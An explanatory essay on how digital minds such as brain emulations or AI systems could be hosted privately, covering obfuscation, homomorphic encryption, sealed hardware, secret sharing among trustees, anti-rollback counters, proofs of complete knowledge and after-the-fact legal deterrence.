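In *Secure homes for digital people*, AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how a host could run a mind without being able to read it. The mind lives in a virtual home that it controls. Obfuscation turns the mind and its home into a single unreadable program with a secret key hidden inside.

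1. The host gives the program the mind's encrypted state and a new input, such as a message from a friend.

2. The program checks its own signature on the state, so the host can't have altered it.

3. It decrypts the state, runs the mind for one step and produces any reply.

4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it to the host.

The host stores the data and supplies the electricity, but sees only encrypted states and whatever the mind chooses to send out.

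The difficulty is that obfuscation is slow. Christiano puts the slowdown at a factor of about ten billion, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. Most of the work could instead use homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting them. Christiano guesses that this might eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation, so an hour of thought would take between four days and six weeks. With further advances, the whole scheme might slow a mind by only a factor of two, but he also considers a factor of 10,000 plausible.

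Cryptography therefore refutes the third premise in principle but not yet in practice. Even if it becomes efficient, the virtual home could have a security flaw, or somebody could persuade the mind to give away its own code.

Tamper-resistant hardware would require much less computation. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could let a foreign state use an AI model on FlexHEG devices in that state's possession. The state could use the model in private but couldn't copy or alter it. A digital mind could run on its host's hardware in the same way, but its protection would depend on how well the enclosure resists tampering.

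Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also think much depends on computer security. They argue that open research would make brain emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. They lean tentatively towards the first view.

A third option is to let an inspector read the mind and then forget what it read. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving a digital inspector full access to a computer. The inspector would report whether a crime is taking place there, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public, so anyone could check how it works. Hanson similarly describes short-lived police copies that study private information and report only violations, and sealed "safes" that release a single bit.

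Such an inspector could enforce rules that nobody knows how to write as a program. For example, it could judge whether a character in the mind's imagination is detailed enough to count as a copy of a real person. But the inspector would read the mind's thoughts, and the mind would have to trust whoever runs it to erase what it saw. The inspector would therefore need its own guarded machine, which again raises the question of who controls the hardware.

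### Dividing custody

If no single enclosure or guard is trustworthy enough, several parties can each hold part of the secret needed to read the mind. The usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two trustees can reconstruct the line and find the key. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through her point could cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use the same arithmetic modulo a prime, with curves of higher degree if more than two trustees have to agree.

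In the hosting scheme, the sealed device would act as the dealer, so no person would ever see the whole key. The host would have the machine and the encrypted data, and the trustees would hold the key shares. If the machine broke, the trustees would check a replacement's attestation and send it their shares, encrypted. The replacement would reconstruct the key only inside its own enclosure.

This arrangement relies on several assumptions. The enclosure must withstand attacks by the host, because the mind's data are unencrypted inside it while the mind runs. The software in the enclosure must not leak the key, and no unencrypted copy of the mind may survive from before it entered the enclosure. Any group of trustees who collude must be too small to reconstruct the key.

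Suppose any five of seven trustees can reconstruct the key, and each trustee has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five join is about six in a million. But if there is a 1 percent chance that one government can give orders to five of them, the risk is at least 1 percent, more than a thousand times as high. Choosing trustees with different loyalties is therefore more important than choosing many of them.

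If five trustees and the host collude, they can read the mind and run it anywhere, and the proofs from the declared machine will remain valid. Replacing the trustees afterwards won't help, because nobody can take back copied data. If the host holds the keys from the start, it doesn't need to collude. The third premise is then true, and the proofs protect the mind's privacy only from outsiders.

Giving every trustee a veto makes collusion much harder but puts the mind's survival at risk. If restarting the mind takes all seven shares, and each trustee has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable or refusing, the mind has a 30 percent chance of being unable to restart after a failure. The device should therefore keep its own working key, so that the mind needs the trustees only when it moves or recovers from a failure.

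### What a host can do without reading anything

A host that can't read the mind still has great power over it. Christiano notes that an operator could run many copies of an obfuscated mind, return it to an earlier state or end it early. A host could also slow the mind down or refuse to let it leave. The table is an inference from how the tools work, not a published result.

| What the host can do | Cryptography | Divided custody | Left to law |
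|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the mind | Can reveal it | Can restart the mind elsewhere | A duty to keep it running |
| Slow or delay it | Can reveal it later | Can move the mind elsewhere | A minimum speed |
| Restore an old state | Can prevent new versions of the past, with trusted hardware | Can put that hardware in other hands | Exact repeats |
| Refuse it a move | No help | Can release the key to a new host | A right to leave, and somewhere to go |
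| Copy its encrypted state | Makes the copy unreadable | Keeps the key from the host | What happens to stored copies |

No code can force a machine to stay on. The mind can send signed messages at regular intervals so that people notice if they stop, and the trustees can then start a backup at another host. But the messages may have stopped only because the network failed, in which case starting the backup would create a second running copy.

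One solution is a lease that works like FlexHEG's expiring licences. The trustees renew it every 24 hours, and once it runs out they can safely start the backup. The mind loses up to a day, plus whatever it experienced since the last backup, and the trustees take over some of the host's power to stop the mind.

The host could also slow the mind down. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation raises the question of whether emulations have a right to live in real time, so that they can interact with the rest of society. At one-thousandth of normal speed, a mind would experience only about five weeks in a century, and it couldn't tell from the inside because the host controls the machine's clock. An outside service could send it the time with a signature that the host can't forge. The host could still delay these messages, so the mind could conclude from each one only that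 it is at least that late.

A host that can restore a mind's old states can also keep retrying until it gets the response it wants. Christiano points out that an attacker could save a mind and try a billion inputs until one made it respond as the attacker wanted. The attacker could do this by seeing only the mind's answers, without access to its thoughts. Hanson expects emulations to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own time, which would give a host at least 288 restore points for each day the emulation experiences.

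Christiano's remedy is a small trusted device with a secret key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the counter's value, then adds one to the counter. The mind accepts an input only if it is signed with the number the mind expects. If the host saves the mind at step 500, gives it one message, and then restores step 500 to try another, the device signs the second message with 501. The restored mind still expects 500, so it rejects the message.

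He also describes a version that needs only very simple devices. Each holds two secrets and can reveal either one, but not both. To accept an input, the mind hashes it into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret one of 100 devices has to reveal. A different input gives a different string, so accepting it with the same devices would require at least one of them to reveal both secrets. Every input uses up 100 devices, so a mind that received one input a second would go through 8.6 million a day, although it could use far fewer by receiving its messages in batches.

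Neither version stops exact repeats. The host still has the signed first message and can use it to run step 500 repeatedly. It would learn nothing, because the mind would think the same thoughts and give the same answer each time. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, a host could make a mind go through its worst hour a thousand times without breaking any of these protections. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to block any step from running twice.

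A ban on keeping old states would also have drawbacks. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a mind's earlier states could approve or veto later changes to it, which would protect it from manipulation. They also want developers to store the states of today's most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive these systems and give them better lives. For a hosted mind, the trustees could hold the keys to such archives, so that the host couldn't open them alone.

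Exclusive hosting does the most harm when the mind is not allowed to leave. Chomanski uses a definition by which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A mind with a single permitted host depends on that host for its existence. Encryption makes this worse, because data locked to one device are useless anywhere else unless somebody releases a key.

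Chomanski argues against giving a monopoly the job of protecting emulated minds, because its staff would have interests of their own and might not know enough to help. Licensing could have a similar problem if companies that profit from licences gain influence over whoever issues them. He would rather let minds earn money, hire competing protection agencies and choose their own citizenship. To allow this, "exclusive" has to mean one host at a time, chosen by the mind from several. Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" from one computer to another can count as survival, so moving need not harm the mind.

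Finally, the host can copy the encrypted state. A mind's data are naturally large, which gives some protection against outside thieves. *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption* (Champion, Waters and Wu) builds on a similar idea, making a secret too large to steal undetected. But the host already has the data on its disks. An encrypted copy is harmless as long as the encryption holds and the key stays secret. If either fails decades later, the mind can't do anything about stored copies.

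### Proving that nobody else has a copy

Exclusive hosting would be much easier to enforce if the host could prove that it had the only copy of the mind. An ordinary proof of knowledge can't show this, because it shows only that the prover has access to a secret and is just as valid if other people know the secret too.

A proof of knowledge doesn't show that any one party knows the secret. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) calls a secret encumbered if its owner can use it only under conditions that somebody else controls. Suppose Alice's voting key exists only inside a secure processor that signs only votes for Bob. She can prove knowledge of the key, but she has never seen it and can't use it to vote for anyone else. She can sell her vote because the buyer can verify this restriction.

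Kelkar and colleagues designed proofs of complete knowledge, which show that somebody can read the whole key and use it for anything. In one version, a secure processor signs a statement that it has run a program exposing the key to its user. The other uses a Bitcoin-mining chip and relies on the arithmetic of a standard proof.

In that standard proof, the prover has a secret w and first commits to a random number r. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the prover replies with

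s = r + c × w.

Let w be 7 and r be 3. For the challenge 2 the answer is 17, which reveals nothing about w to someone who doesn't know r. But anyone who also sees the answer to challenge 5, which is 38, can calculate (38 − 17) / (5 − 2) = 7. Two answers with the same r give away the secret. (The real calculation is again modulo a large number.)

Kelkar and colleagues make the prover put its answers to challenges about a secret key into a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. To solve it in time, the prover almost certainly has to try several challenges on a mining chip. These chips accept only unencrypted inputs, so whoever operates the chip can see two answers and work out the key. The verifier receives only the winning answer and learns nothing about the key.

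The time limit prevents the prover from hiding the calculation in a secure processor, because a modern mining chip is about two million times as fast as an ordinary processor. Even 10,000 processors together would be about 200 times too slow. Kelkar and colleagues calculate that eight rounds are enough with a modern chip and twelve with an old one that cost them about $100.

Complete knowledge guarantees that some party can extract the whole key, but several parties may be able to, and Kelkar and colleagues note that the prover need not be one of them. This is the wrong guarantee for exclusive hosting, because anyone who can read the whole key can also copy it. A proof of complete knowledge also stays valid forever, because nothing can undo the fact that someone was once able to read the key.

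A hosted mind needs something closer to the encumbrance that Kelkar and colleagues want to prevent. A sealed device can generate a random key and attest that its program will never release it. If the device is sound, no other copy of that key exists. This attestation is the nearest thing to a proof of exclusive possession, and it depends entirely on the hardware root of trust.

A mind is much harder to cover in this way than a key that the device creates itself, because the mind usually existed somewhere else first, as a brain scan or on the computers that trained it. Christiano acknowledges that protection against copying begins only once the mind has set it up, and that someone with an earlier copy could set it up separately for many duplicates. An AI system trained inside sealed devices from the beginning could avoid this problem. For a human emulation, the scanner would have to be inside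 the guarded area too.

A copy of a key with one wrong digit is useless, but a copy of a mind with a few wrong synapses may still be the same person, or at least someone who can suffer. A mind also can't replace itself after a leak, whereas a key's owner can cancel the key and make a new one.

Quantum physics offers a partial solution, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Christiano sketches a scheme in which a mind needs a quantum secret to take each step, and each step irreversibly changes the secret. He puts the odds that this can work at 85 percent or higher, though it needs further research. It would remove the need to trust whoever makes the counter. But it would protect only the permission to run the mind, so it too would be useless against an unencrypted copy made earlier.

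### Weaker bargains

A government could settle for less than full coverage, most obviously by covering only large amounts of computation. This would exempt any mind that fits on one chip, and could also exempt larger minds that run slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind at a thousandth of normal speed would need about a thousandth of the processing power. Counting memory as well as speed would cover many of these minds.

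Another option is to regulate only what the mind sends out. The host would prove that each output came from the registered mind and obeyed the rules, and nobody would account for the rest of the mind's computation. Of all the options, this one leaves the mind the most privacy and makes the most use of zero knowledge. But the mind could then do anything to the minds it creates inside its own thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman call such abuse "mind crime" and say that regulations may have to restrict harm that takes place entirely within an AI's private thoughts. Whether inspecting those thoughts is compatible with a right to freedom of thought is a separate question.

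The third bargain is to punish violations after the fact. If an offender gains G and has a probability p of being caught, a penalty F deters a rational offender only if

p × F > G.

With a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter illegal copying. An alternative is to reduce the gain. Hanson argues that low wages among emulations would remove most of the profit from enslaving them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody can win an election by creating voters, although this would disadvantage copies who had no say in their creation. Neither measure would deter someone who copies a mind out of cruelty or curiosity.

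Abuse is also unlikely to be detected, because the victim may have no way to contact anyone. Bostrom and Shulman compare the protection digital minds need to the services that guard children against abuse. Chomanski is sceptical of this model and cites studies that found mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. For minds that can't speak for themselves, such as emulated animals, he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would encourage strangers to look for abuse, though he notes that it would also give them a reason to want it to happen.

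Commitments could make later punishment more effective at declared hosts. The host would publish a commitment to the mind's state every hour. If evidence of a crime appeared, a court could order whoever held the keys to open the commitments for the relevant hours. Nobody could have rewritten the record in the meantime. The court would read the mind's thoughts from those hours, but its other thoughts would stay private.
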